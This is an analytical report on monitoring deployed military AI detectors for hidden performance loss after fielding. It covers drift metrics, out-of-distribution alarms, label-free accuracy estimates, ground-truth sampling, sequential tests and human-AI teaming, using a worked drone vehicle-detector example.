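Some failures were obvious to users, such as a lost drone picture or a flickering box. Detecting the rest required an independent check of the output, such as a data recorder or images with known answers. In the table, the visible signal is what a crew would have seen or a maintenance log would have recorded, and the hidden loss is the drop in performance that the signal did not show.

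| Case | Got worse? | Cause | Visible signal | Hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in the Philippines and Ukraine | Yes | Jungle, snow and damaged tanks absent from the training data | Models ran and marked objects | Success reportedly fell from 70% to 30% in the Philippines; scores fell to 10–30% in Ukraine |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Yes | Clock error that grew with running time | More than 100 hours without a break | Could not track a Scud after about 20 hours |
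| Radio-controlled drones and GPS-guided missiles under jamming | Yes | Enemy jamming | Weapon passed its checks and launched normally | Missed targets, at an unknown rate |
| Targeting device in Afghanistan, 2001 | Yes | Coordinates reset after a loss of power | Device came back on | Own position in place of the enemy's |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Yes | Outdated record and weak checks | More than 1,000 targets struck in a day | School still listed as a military site |
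| Patriots in Iraq, 2003 | Unclear | Target classification, firing rules and trust in automation | Batteries tracked, fired and hit | Friendly aircraft treated as threats |
| Maven in Somalia, 2017 | No | Immature models | Software would run if connected | More than half of detections wrong |
| Air Force experiment, reported in 2021 | No | Training data from too narrow a range of views | Confidence of about 90% | Accuracy of about 25% |
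| American drones with AI guidance | No | Late algorithms, difficult integration and spray on lenses | Occasional recognition of a destroyer | No reliable target recognition |
| Language models for tactical planning | No | Poor handling of three-dimensional space | Service returned a plan | Poor courses of action |

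## Monitoring the software, its inputs and its outputs

Between tests, a second program can check a fielded model for signs of trouble by automatically measuring the software, its inputs and its outputs without ground truth. This technical monitoring runs all day at little cost. It could have raised an alarm when the unit using the vehicle detector moved to snowy ground, but it is much less useful for finding out how many vehicles the detector misses.

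In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues. The report distinguishes "operational monitoring", which checks whether a system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, from "functionality monitoring", which checks whether it continues to work as intended. Despite its name, NIST's operational monitoring is close to the availability count and has little to do with operational effectiveness.

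### Service signals

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends every few seconds to show that it is running. Latency is the time between when the program receives an input and when it answers. The error rate is the share of requests that end in a fault instead of an answer.

These signals catch crashes and overloads. Video at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame. If the detector's processor overheats and needs 50 milliseconds, it can handle only 20 of the 30 frames each second. The heartbeat continues, but the latency shows the slowdown. Over snow, none of the three signals would change, because the model does the same arithmetic on a white frame as on a brown one.

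A service signal sometimes reflects performance. *Towards Resilient Autonomous Navigation of Drones* (2020) describes software that estimates a drone's position from camera images. Position updates arrived less often when the drone moved fast or the surroundings had few features, so the engineers used a falling update rate as an alarm. The software could also produce inconsistent positions without reporting more uncertainty, so they added a check for sudden jumps. That check works because a drone cannot move 50 metres in an instant. A vehicle detector has no such physical limit to check against, because when it reports no vehicles, the road may really be empty.

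Service records are also hard to assemble. Drone video may pass through an aircraft, a ground station, a server and an analyst's screen, each with its own log and clock. If the detector starts to report fewer vehicles at 14:05, someone has to match the logs to find out whether the data link was dropping frames then. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how to monitor a system in an "air-gapped" environment, which has no connection to outside networks. Classified military systems often run in such environments.

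The NIST report concentrates on generative AI. It draws on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. This makes it good evidence that practitioners struggle with these problems, but it does not measure how often they cause monitoring to fail.

### Changes in the inputs

The simplest input checks compare the drone's position, the date and the camera's software version with the conditions in the approval, and raise an alarm if they differ. A program can do this without examining the picture.

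The software version matters because a small change in a sensor can disrupt a model's outputs. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that screened X-ray images for breast cancer. A software update to the X-ray equipment altered pixel brightness, and the share of patients called back for further examination tripled, although nobody had changed the model.

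Engineers distinguish two main kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as more snow in the video. It is written P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X), where X stands for the inputs and the subscripts for two periods. Concept drift is a change in the relation between an input and the correct answer, y, written P₁(y|X) ≠ P₂(y|X). For example, if the enemy starts to drape trucks in sand-coloured netting, a sand-coloured mound beside the road, which in earlier video was always a heap of earth, is now sometimes a truck.

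Rotalinti and colleagues also count a change in the mix of correct answers as data drift, for instance if trucks become rarer on the road. These changes often happen together, and the researchers warn that a fall in performance is not enough to tell which one caused it.

The population stability index (PSI) expresses data drift as a single number. Engineers sort the inputs into bins and compare each bin's share in the field with its share in a reference set, such as the test data:

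PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here a is the actual share of a bin, e is its expected share, and the sum runs over all the bins. No term can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. If snowy frames rise from 2% to 40% of the detector's input, the calculation is:

| Bin | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.996 | 1.138 |
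| Not snowy | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.38 | −0.491 | 0.186 |

The PSI is about 1.3. It would reach 0.25, a customary alarm level, if snow appeared in about 14% of the frames. Qlik's *Monitoring data drift in deployed models*, the documentation for a commercial analytics product, recommends that users consider retraining a model when the PSI exceeds that level. The level is a rule of thumb and does not correspond to any particular loss of recall.

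The result also depends on the bins. If engineers had sorted the frames into day and night, the PSI could have stayed at zero even as snow covered the ground. If the reference set had contained no snow, e would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Engineers usually substitute a small number for e, and the PSI varies with the number they choose. With 40% snow in the field, an e of 0.001 gives a PSI of about 2.6, and an e of 0.0001 gives about 3.5.

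Other drift tests calculate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a quantity such as brightness in the reference set and in the field. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation for a toolkit that checks image data, warns that such tests become too sensitive when the batch is very large. A shift in average brightness of 0.02 standard deviations is almost certainly harmless, but with 10,000 frames it is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2 standard errors, enough to set off a typical alarm. One of DataEval's tests therefore treats every batch as having at most 75 images, so that only a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations or more triggers it. With small batches, the tests can miss a real change.

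### Changes in the outputs

Output checks track the number of boxes the detector draws, the confidence scores attached to them and the mix of object types.

On the road with 20 vehicles an hour, the detector makes 22 reports an hour over semi-desert, including 5 false alarms. Over snow, a recall of 0.65 gives 13 hits, so it makes 18 reports an hour if the false alarms stay the same. An hourly count can easily vary by 5 by chance, so 18 reports in a single hour don't show that recall has fallen. Over a full day the count falls from about 528 to 432, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. But the count would fall by the same amount if traffic dropped from 20 vehicles an hour to about 15.

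A check on the model's confidence ignores many harmless changes. If the lighting changes but the model remains as certain as before, the check raises no alarm, whereas a check on the pixels might. However, DataEval points out that a confidence check misses any change that makes the model confidently wrong.

### When the alarm and the recall disagree

In this table, the vehicle detector watches the same road in five situations. The PSI uses the snowy and snow-free bins, and the example assumes five false alarms an hour throughout.

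| Situation | Heartbeat | PSI | Reports per hour | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test conditions, 20 vehicles an hour | Normal | 0 | 22 | 0.85 |
| 40% snowy frames | Normal | 1.3 | 20 | 0.77 |
| 40% snowy frames, with a detector that copes well with snow | Normal | 1.3 | 22 | 0.85 |
| New camouflage on the vehicles | Normal | 0 | 11 | 0.30 |
| Traffic thins to 7 vehicles an hour | Normal | 0 | 11 | 0.85 |

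A drift alarm can go off even when recall has not fallen. The PSI over snow is 1.3 for both detectors because it is calculated only from the frames.

Real models also differ in how much accuracy they lose when their inputs change. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three image classifiers on one public collection of aerial scenes and ran them on two others. On one of the new collections, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for the ResNet-18 model and from 98.8% to 91.5% for the ViT-B/16 model, so ResNet-18 lost almost twice as many percentage points. The models labelled whole scenes, which is a different task from finding vehicles. The collections also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment does not show which difference lowered the accuracy.

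A monitor may be designed to raise an alarm before the system fails. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts a drone's next movement and compares it with the measured one. The drift measure rises as small discrepancies accumulate, even though the drone may still be following its path accurately. The warning gives the crew time to act, but it is not evidence that the drone has already failed at its task.

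Recall can also collapse without a drift alarm. A truck that measures 40 by 20 pixels fills about 0.04% of a high-definition frame, so netting over it hardly changes the frame's overall brightness or colour, and it does not change the share of snowy frames. Camouflage does reduce the number of reports, but the table shows the same 11 reports an hour for camouflage and for thin traffic. The detector misses 14 of 20 vehicles under camouflage and about 1 of 7 in thin traffic.

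Decoys lower precision first, because the detector reports inflatable trucks as real ones. Recall may then also fall if operators raise the confidence threshold to reduce false alarms, since the detector will miss some real trucks. The National Academies committee lists camouflage, concealment and deception among the ways an enemy could attack the Air Force's AI even if its cyber defences are strong. A monitor that compares only overall input statistics is therefore weakest against an opponent who is trying to fool the model.

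### Alarms for unfamiliar images

Unlike a drift test, which compares whole batches of images, an out-of-distribution alarm scores each image separately by how unusual it is compared with the training data. It can therefore catch a few strange images in a batch that looks ordinary overall. In one common method, a neural network converts every image into a list of numbers, and the monitor calculates the average distance from a new image to, for example, the ten most similar training images. The alarm sounds if that distance is much larger than is normal among the training images.

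Almansour and Tonguz tested six methods of scoring how unusual a single image is, including one based on the model's confidence. They used the change that had lowered ResNet-18's performance by nearly 14 points, and measured how often a randomly chosen shifted image would be scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect method would achieve 1, and guessing would achieve 0.5. The six methods achieved 0.71 to 0.77. When set to catch 95% of the shifted images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones.

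Suppose a drone records 1,000 familiar frames and 20 strange ones. At the lowest of those false alarm rates, the monitor would flag 19 of the strange frames and 830 of the familiar ones. Only about 1 alarm in 45 would be correct, and the crew would probably switch the monitor off.

Tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift better. The Cramér-von Mises test had consistently high detection rates even with groups of 16, while others needed more images. A group test takes longer because the monitor must first collect the images, and it does not identify which image is unusual. The detection rate is calculated only from shifted groups, so it does not show how often a test would give a false alarm when the ground had not changed.

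### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

A model's confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy. If 100 reports have an average confidence of 0.80, about 80 of them should be correct. This assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that reports with a confidence of 0.80 are right 80% of the time. The model must be calibrated in the new conditions as well as in the test.

For a detector, this average estimates precision. Estimating recall also requires the candidates that the detector rejected because their confidence was below the threshold. Suppose there are 200 such candidates with an average confidence of 0.07. About 14 of them should be real vehicles, so the estimated recall is 80/(80 + 14), or 0.85. But if another 29 vehicles blend into the snow so well that the detector generates no candidates for them, the true recall is 80/(94 + 29), or 0.65. The confidence scores don't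 reflect this lower recall because those 29 vehicles have no scores.

Average thresholded confidence is a variation that does not need perfectly calibrated scores. If a classifier is right on 850 of 1,000 labelled test images, engineers choose a cut-off that 850 of the confidence scores exceed. They then estimate accuracy in the field as the share of scores above that cut-off, so if 650 of 1,000 field images score above it, the estimate is 65%. The method still assumes that a given confidence score indicates the same chance of being right in the field as in the test.

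The Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored research centre, used a measure based on this method in a tool called Portend. *Using Drift Planning to Improve Safety of Visual Navigation* (Hansen, Echeverria and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers add artificial drift to test data, measure how the model responds, and set an alarm for the point at which confidence falls below what the system needs. The researchers tried Portend in simulation on a drone that navigates by matching camera images, and they report that it effectively detected drift that degraded performance. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, and better than borrowing 0.25 from business software. But developers can only simulate changes they have thought of, so an alarm tuned on fog may not respond to new camouflage.

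The assumption about confidence often fails when conditions change. In the Air Force missile experiment, the estimated accuracy would have been about 90% when the true accuracy was about 25%. *DrIFT* (2024) also tested drone-detection models on images from fourteen combinations of settings. As the images differed more from the training conditions, average precision fell and calibration error rose. Confidence therefore became a worse guide to accuracy as performance declined, which is when an operator would most need it.

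Researchers have tried to correct the estimates. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, attribute much of the problem to overconfident models and rare classes. If 95% of objects are cars, a correction that suits cars can improve the average even if it makes the scores for trucks worse. Their tool, MOVAL, therefore adjusts the confidence for each class separately. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) adds a check on how widely the model's answers spread over the possible classes. A model that confidently labels nearly everything a truck would score well on confidence but badly on spread. The low spread score is a useful warning if the real traffic is mixed, but it would be misleading if the model were observing a convoy made up only of trucks.

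Another approach is to test whether a detector gives consistent answers. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, make several altered copies of each image and measure how well the detector's boxes overlap from one copy to the next. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. On two public image collections, the score had more than 90% congruence with measures that require labelled images, including F1, which combines precision and recall. These were not military images, and no enemy was trying to hide anything in them. If the detector misses a camouflaged truck in every copy, there are no boxes around it to compare, so the score cannot reflect the miss.

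A monitor can also learn the link between such scores and performance. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) uses corrupted versions of images to study how label-free scores relate to a detector's true performance, then uses regression to predict performance on new images. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) extends the idea to models new to the evaluator, using labelled examples from other models. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests only whether a classifier has become worse than it was on a labelled test set, without estimating by how much. That yes-or-no answer might be enough for a program manager who needs a trigger criterion.

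All of these methods rely on the assumption that something learned from labelled data still holds in the field. Some models on drones can be monitored without it because the correct answer arrives almost at once, whereas a vehicle detector never receives the correct answer for the trucks it missed. *LiLib* (2026) describes a model that predicts how much a drone's radio signal will weaken on its way to the ground. The drone then measures the signal and calculates the error. In a typical setting, an alarm sounds when the average error over the last 20 measurements exceeds 4.5 decibels, about twice the normal level.

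### A sick system or hard conditions

Even a reliable sign that performance has fallen does not reveal the cause. A dirty lens, heavy rain and an outdated model can all lower a detection rate, but a technician can fix only the lens. *Meets Expectations*, a 2026 study by Borth, Tiemann and Barbini from the Dutch research organisation TNO, shows how a monitor for automated vehicles can distinguish between these causes.

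Their monitor is a Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Rain, fog and scratches on the lens affect the contrast of the image, and faults in the electronics add noise. Contrast, noise and the quality of the model determine how often the vehicle detects a pedestrian. The researchers used a driving simulator and a set of artificial street scenes to estimate how the model behaves.

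A small invented calculation shows why the weather matters. Suppose a camera has a 5% chance of a lens fault. In clear weather, the detection rate is low 90% of the time with a faulty lens and 5% of the time with a good one. If the monitor records a low rate in clear weather, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

In heavy rain, the rate is low 95% of the time with a faulty lens and 80% of the time with a good one. The probability of a fault is then:

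(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.06

The same low rate is a good reason to inspect the lens on a clear day and almost no reason in heavy rain.

Borth and colleagues work through two cases in which the detection rate was too low. In the first, the rain was within the vehicle's design limits, an inspection had ruled out severe scratches, and the model was known to work at the available contrast. The net calculated that more than 53% of the input did not meet the expected signal quality, which suggested a problem with the lens or the signal processing. In the second, input quality could not explain the low detection rate, so they suspected the model. A contrast of 25 on a scale of 100 should always have been enough, but the net calculated a probability of about 60% that it was not. The model might need clearer images than it should, or its training data might have left out some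 kinds of people, such as children.

The vehicle has no true count of pedestrians, so the researchers also use later detections to check earlier ones. If the camera detects someone at 10 metres, that person was probably also in view at 20 metres. The monitor can then calculate how often the model detected the person at the longer distance. A drone unit could do the same with a vehicle that the detector finds only halfway along a road. But the check covers only objects that the detector eventually finds, so it would not register a truck that the detector misses for the whole journey.

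Good conditions can also hide a fault. The researchers give the example of a lens that deteriorates just as the weather improves, so the detection rate stays level. A monitor that accounts for the weather would predict a rise in the rate and could raise an alarm when it does not occur.

The study demonstrates a method but does not report how often its diagnoses are right. Its probabilities come largely from simulated streets, and the net can only diagnose causes that engineers have included. A military version would need to include camouflage and decoys, but there is little data for estimating how often an enemy will use them or how well they will work.

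### After an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone knows how to respond. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. They also wanted baselines for normal performance and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction.

Automatic retraining is often a poor response to drift. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) finds that methods which treat drift as a signal to retrain work well when retraining is cheap, but recommend it far too often when it is expensive. Retraining a military detector can be very expensive, because engineers may need thousands of newly labelled images, as they did for Maven in Ukraine, and must test each new version.

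Engineers can plan some of this work in advance. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, examined drift in data for detecting network intrusions and malicious software. They recommend dividing past data into segments to estimate how quickly it loses its value, and therefore how long a system will last before it needs complete retraining. If accuracy starts at 95%, falls by 2 points a month and must not drop below 85%, the system has a shelf life of five months. This method suits gradual change but not sudden change, such as an enemy repainting its trucks overnight.

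A sensible first response to an alarm about the vehicle detector would be to label a small sample of recent video and measure recall directly, which takes far less work than retraining. Analysts would also need to check some samples when no alarm has sounded, because new camouflage might not trigger one.

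## Measuring mission results in the field

Mission monitoring measures whether the unit using a system achieves the results officials approved the system for. For the unit watching the road, this starts with finding out how many vehicles actually passed.

Detection is one of the easier military tasks to monitor because there is a correct answer to check against. Pomales (2025), of the non-profit MITRE Corporation, notes that perception tasks such as recognising tanks in images mostly involve sorting things into categories, so testers can know the correct output. A battle plan has no single correct version, so experts have to judge it.

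### Where ground truth comes from

A unit in the field has five main sources of ground truth, and each one is slow or biased in its own way.

| Source | Typical delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor, such as a roadside radar | Minutes | May have the same blind spots as the camera |
| Later analyst review of recorded video | Hours to weeks | Analysts overlook hidden vehicles too |
| Damage assessment after a strike | Hours to weeks | Covers only what commanders chose to strike |
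| Planted targets, such as the unit's own trucks | Same day | Friendly drivers do not hide as an enemy would |
| Exercises with a tracker on every vehicle | Months between exercises | Terrain and tactics may differ from the operation |

The second sensor doesn't have to register every vehicle. If a radar registers 50 vehicles in a day and the detector found 32 of them, the detector's recall on those vehicles is 0.64. That is a fair estimate for the whole road if the 50 were no easier for the detector to find than the rest. A second camera would often not meet this condition, because fog or netting can hide the same truck from both cameras. The truck then drops out of the calculation, and the recall estimate is too high.

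Analyst review can also overstate a detector's recall. Suppose 100 vehicles pass and the detector finds 65. Analysts who watch the recording see 90, and the ten they overlook are all among the detector's misses. Measured recall is then 65/90, or 0.72, instead of 0.65. Analysts should watch the video without the detector's boxes, since boxes draw attention to what the detector found and a screen without them suggests there is nothing to find.

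Labels can be wrong, and CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) points out that a model's results can help find the errors. If the detector reports a vehicle with high confidence where the analyst marked nothing, someone should look again. But reviewing only disagreements doesn't uncover a truck that both the analyst and the detector missed.

Damage assessment is of little use for measuring recall because commanders rarely strike a vehicle that nobody reported. It can, however, expose a false alarm that led to a strike.

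User complaints are easy to collect, but they are a biased sample of errors. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), a civilian rail study, participants rated a system lower when it missed people who were easy to see or in danger, and praised it for finding people the participants could not yet see themselves. A drone crew that judged its detector this way would complain when it missed a truck in plain view but not when it missed a camouflaged one.

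### Checking only what the detector reports

The most convenient check is for the crew to open each report and note whether it is right, but this check would find no errors over snow.

| | Semi-desert | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that passed | 100 | 100 |
| Vehicles found | 85 | 65 |
| False alarms | 13 | 10 |
| Precision | 85/98 = 0.87 | 65/75 = 0.87 |
| Vehicles missed | 15 | 35 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.65 |

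The crew sees a precision of 87% both times. The 20 extra misses never appear on its screen, so the crew has no reason to check them. Statisticians call this verification bias, an error that arises when a test's result determines which cases are checked.

A log of the crew's corrections has the same gap. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) offer a checklist for military AI projects that includes ways for users to correct a model's recommendations and procedures for monitoring performance and deciding when to retrain. Both are sensible, but a project cannot detect a fall in recall from corrections to the boxes on the screen.

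Analysts can estimate how many vehicles a detector misses by auditing randomly chosen video, including video in which the detector found nothing. Suppose a week's recording of a quiet road consists of 6,000 ten-second clips, or nearly 17 hours, with no more than one vehicle in a clip. The detector marks a vehicle in 75 clips and is right in 65 of them. Analysts check all 75. They also watch a random fifth of the other 5,925 clips, which takes about 3.3 hours, and find 7 vehicles that the detector missed.

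Since they watched a fifth of those clips, the estimated number of misses is 7 × 5, or 35. Estimated recall is 65/(65 + 35), or 0.65.

The estimate is unbiased, except for vehicles the analysts overlook, but it is imprecise. A count of 7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 14, so recall could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.82. One week's audit rules out the old recall of 0.85 but not the required minimum of 0.80.

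### How many vehicles are enough

A unit can work out in advance how many confirmed vehicles it needs to test whether the detector's recall has fallen. A confirmed vehicle is one that the unit knows about from a source other than the detector, whether or not the detector found it. The unit chooses the significance level, which is the chance of declaring a fall when recall has not changed, and the power, which is the chance of noticing a real fall of a given size. Here they are 5% and 90%. The test is one-sided because only a fall matters.

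With the usual normal approximation, the number needed is:

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old recall and p₁ is the lower recall the unit wants to detect. The constants 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 90% power.

For a fall from 0.85 to 0.65, the two terms in the numerator are 0.587 and 0.611. Their sum divided by 0.20 is 5.99, and the square of that is 35.9, so the unit needs about 36 vehicles. For a fall to 0.75, the terms are 0.587 and 0.555. Their sum divided by 0.10 is 11.42, so the unit needs about 131 vehicles, almost four times as many for a fall half the size.

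The approximation is a little optimistic for small samples. With 36 vehicles, an exact calculation gives an 8% chance of nine or more misses when recall is still 0.85. By the same calculation, a test that meets both error rates needs about 42 vehicles and a threshold of eleven misses for declaring a fall in recall.

How long this takes depends on the source of ground truth. On a road with 20 vehicles an hour, two hours of fully reviewed video would contain more than the 36 vehicles needed to establish the larger fall. But if the enemy hides its trucks well, video review is not good enough, and the unit may depend on patrols or a radar that confirm only four vehicles a week. Establishing the larger fall then takes 9 weeks and the smaller one 33 weeks, and the snow could melt in either period.

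The calculation also assumes that the detector's result for each vehicle is independent of its results for the others. Ten trucks in one convoy pass under the same light and cloud, so the detector will tend to find or miss them together. Ten confirmed vehicles from one convoy therefore provide much less evidence of the detector's performance than ten from separate days.

### Testing as the results come in

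A unit that waits for its 36th vehicle before running the test makes no use of the evidence from the first 35 until then. It could instead repeat the test every week on all the data so far, but each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm from bad luck alone, so the overall risk would rise above 5%.

Sequential methods account for these repeated looks. One of the simplest is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". The unit keeps a running score that starts at 0. Each confirmed vehicle the detector missed adds 3 points, and each one it found subtracts 1, but the score never drops below 0. The unit investigates if the score reaches a limit, say 10. If the detector misses two vehicles, finds one, and then misses two more, the score goes from 0 to 3, 6, 5, 8 and 11, and the unit investigates after the fifth vehicle.

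The points reflect the strength of the evidence. A miss is 2.3 times as likely (0.35/0.15) at a recall of 0.65 as at 0.85, and a hit is 0.76 times as likely (0.65/0.85). The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.85 and −0.27, a ratio of roughly 3 to −1.

A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but a slower response. The table gives the average number of confirmed vehicles for two limits when the score starts at 0.

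| Limit | Between false alarms | To notice a fall to 0.65 | To notice a fall to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 19 | 42 |
| 14 | 762 | 28 | 77 |

At four vehicles a week, a limit of 10 detects the larger fall in about 5 weeks on average, compared with 9 for the 36-vehicle test, but gives roughly one false alarm a year. A limit of 14 takes 7 weeks and gives a false alarm less than once in three years, about as often as repeating the 36-vehicle test would. Even the higher limit detects the smaller fall in 19 weeks on average, compared with 33 for the 131-vehicle test. Part of that difference comes from accepting more false alarms than repeating the 131-vehicle test would give.

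These are averages, so some units will wait longer. Each false alarm leads to an unnecessary evaluation, and after several, a crew may stop taking the alarms seriously. A sequential chart also doesn't correct verification bias. If the crew records only vehicles that the detector reported, the chart has no misses to add and the score stays at 0 indefinitely.

### The crew and the detector together

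The patrol acts on what the crew reports, so the mission result depends only partly on the detector's recall. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has focused on the technical product's performance and reliability and neglected how it works with its operators.

Over snow, the crew receives 75 reports, 65 of them correct. Suppose it rejects 8 of the 10 false alarms but also rejects 5 real vehicles. The main measures are then:

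- Overridden errors: 8 of 10 false alarms, or 80%.
- Over-reliance: 2 of 10 false alarms accepted, or 20%.
- Disuse: 5 of 65 correct reports rejected, or 8%.

The crew passes 62 reports to the patrol, of which 60 are right. Its precision is 0.97, much better than the detector's, but the patrol is told about only 60 of the 100 vehicles. A count of the crew's 13 overrides would not separate the eight good decisions from the five bad ones.

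Over-reliance can also lead a crew to stop watching the video, and then nobody finds the 35 vehicles the detector missed. This does not show up in the 75 reports. If the crew keeps watching and finds 7 of the missed vehicles, recall for the whole team rises from 0.60 to 0.67. To measure this, the unit again needs independently confirmed vehicles.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides rare experimental evidence on how future officers use AI advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point each classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most trials they then received advice that was right or wrong at random, from a source described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries,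 all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%.

The low percentages for wrong advice are shares of all these trials, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets' advantage may come from training, but they also knew more about AI, and the surveys took place three years apart.

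The 44% for rejected advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, which would be a subset of the trials with advice. But they count 516 trials for the cadets, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 easier trials × 44% with advice ≈ 519). If the count includes cadets who were right the first time and kept their answer, the rejection rate greatly overstates their reluctance to take good advice.

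Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the experimenters described the source as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested source is sensible if the tests are relevant. A crew using a detector over snow could trust it too much because they know it passed thorough tests, when those tests took place over semi-desert. The experiment could not measure whether people overlook what an AI fails to report, which is the more important error for a vehicle detector, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

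A human check does not guarantee a better result than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, cites a meta-analysis in which human-AI teams could do worse than the AI alone. The review goes too far when it calls people "cognitively incapable" of reliable oversight, because the invented crew above would be useful despite its mistakes.

### Speed and workload

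Time to decision should run from when a vehicle comes into view until the patrol receives a report. An average over reported vehicles leaves out the missed ones and may even improve as recall falls. At two minutes per check, the crew needs 196 minutes for the 98 reports over semi-desert and 150 for the 75 over snow. The queue is shorter over snow even though the detector misses more vehicles there. The share of all vehicles that the crew reports within, say, five minutes would avoid this problem because it counts missed vehicles.

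Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) used it in a civilian experiment in which 24 people guided a swarm of robots with two interfaces. Average workload on the 21-point scale was 11.87 when they steered the swarm directly and 9.66 when they worked through a robot that herded the others. Each person used both interfaces, so the two averages cover the same people.

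Military evidence is more limited. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes four analysts who compiled a target report by hand, checking features in an image against a manual. They rated the mental demand at 6.0 out of 7 but were confident that they had done the job well. These ratings are a useful baseline, but they come from very few people, and analysts would need to do the same task with software to show whether it lowers the demand.

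Operators' estimates of their own performance are a poor substitute for measured results. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators thought they could manage 7.54 drones on average with an AI adviser and 6.83 without one. These figures come from a questionnaire that measured confidence, so an overconfident crew would give a higher number.

The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing recommends measuring workload in both normal and unusual conditions, and situational awareness by more than self-report. It says testers should assess training on representative users, not engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. It also warns that people often lose engagement as AI takes over their tasks, and suggests evaluating both the system and its users again after fielding.

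### Compared with what?

A recall of 0.65 over snow is below the required 0.80, which is a good reason to evaluate the detector again. Whether the unit should switch it off in the meantime depends on what the unit would do without it.

| Comparison | Recall over snow | Detector at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved minimum | 0.80 | Falls short |
| Crew with time to watch all the video | 0.90 | Worse |
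| Crew with time to watch 40% of the video | 0.36 | Better |
| Older detector | 0.50 | Better |

A crew finds 90% of the vehicles in the video it watches, so a crew that can watch only 40% of the video finds 36% of the vehicles (0.40 × 0.90). A degraded detector is much better than none for that crew. The unit could keep using the detector, tell the patrol how much it misses, and spend any spare analyst time on video where the detector drew no boxes.

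The older system has to be tested in the same conditions, because its score from a test over semi-desert would be no more relevant than the new detector's. The guidebook lists back-to-back testing, in which two models process the same data, and this also makes a small sample more informative. Suppose 100 vehicles pass over snow. Both detectors find 45, only the new one finds another 20, only the old one finds another 5, and neither finds the last 30. The comparison depends on the 25 vehicles that only one detector found. If the detectors were equally good, the new one would find at least 20 of those 25 only about 0.2% of the time.

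Measuring the crew's unaided performance is harder once the detector is in use. The unit could turn the detector off during randomly chosen shifts when another source is monitoring the road. Choosing only quiet shifts would be safer but would overstate how well the crew performs without the detector. The crew may also lose skills they no longer practise, which would make the detector look more valuable by comparison.

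A U.S. Senate bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, would require research that measures how people perform before they use AI, during routine use and after its removal, and how long they take to recover their skills. The bill would have the Pentagon start its assessment by August 2027. Many crews will have used AI for years by then, so it may be too late to get a baseline from before they used it.

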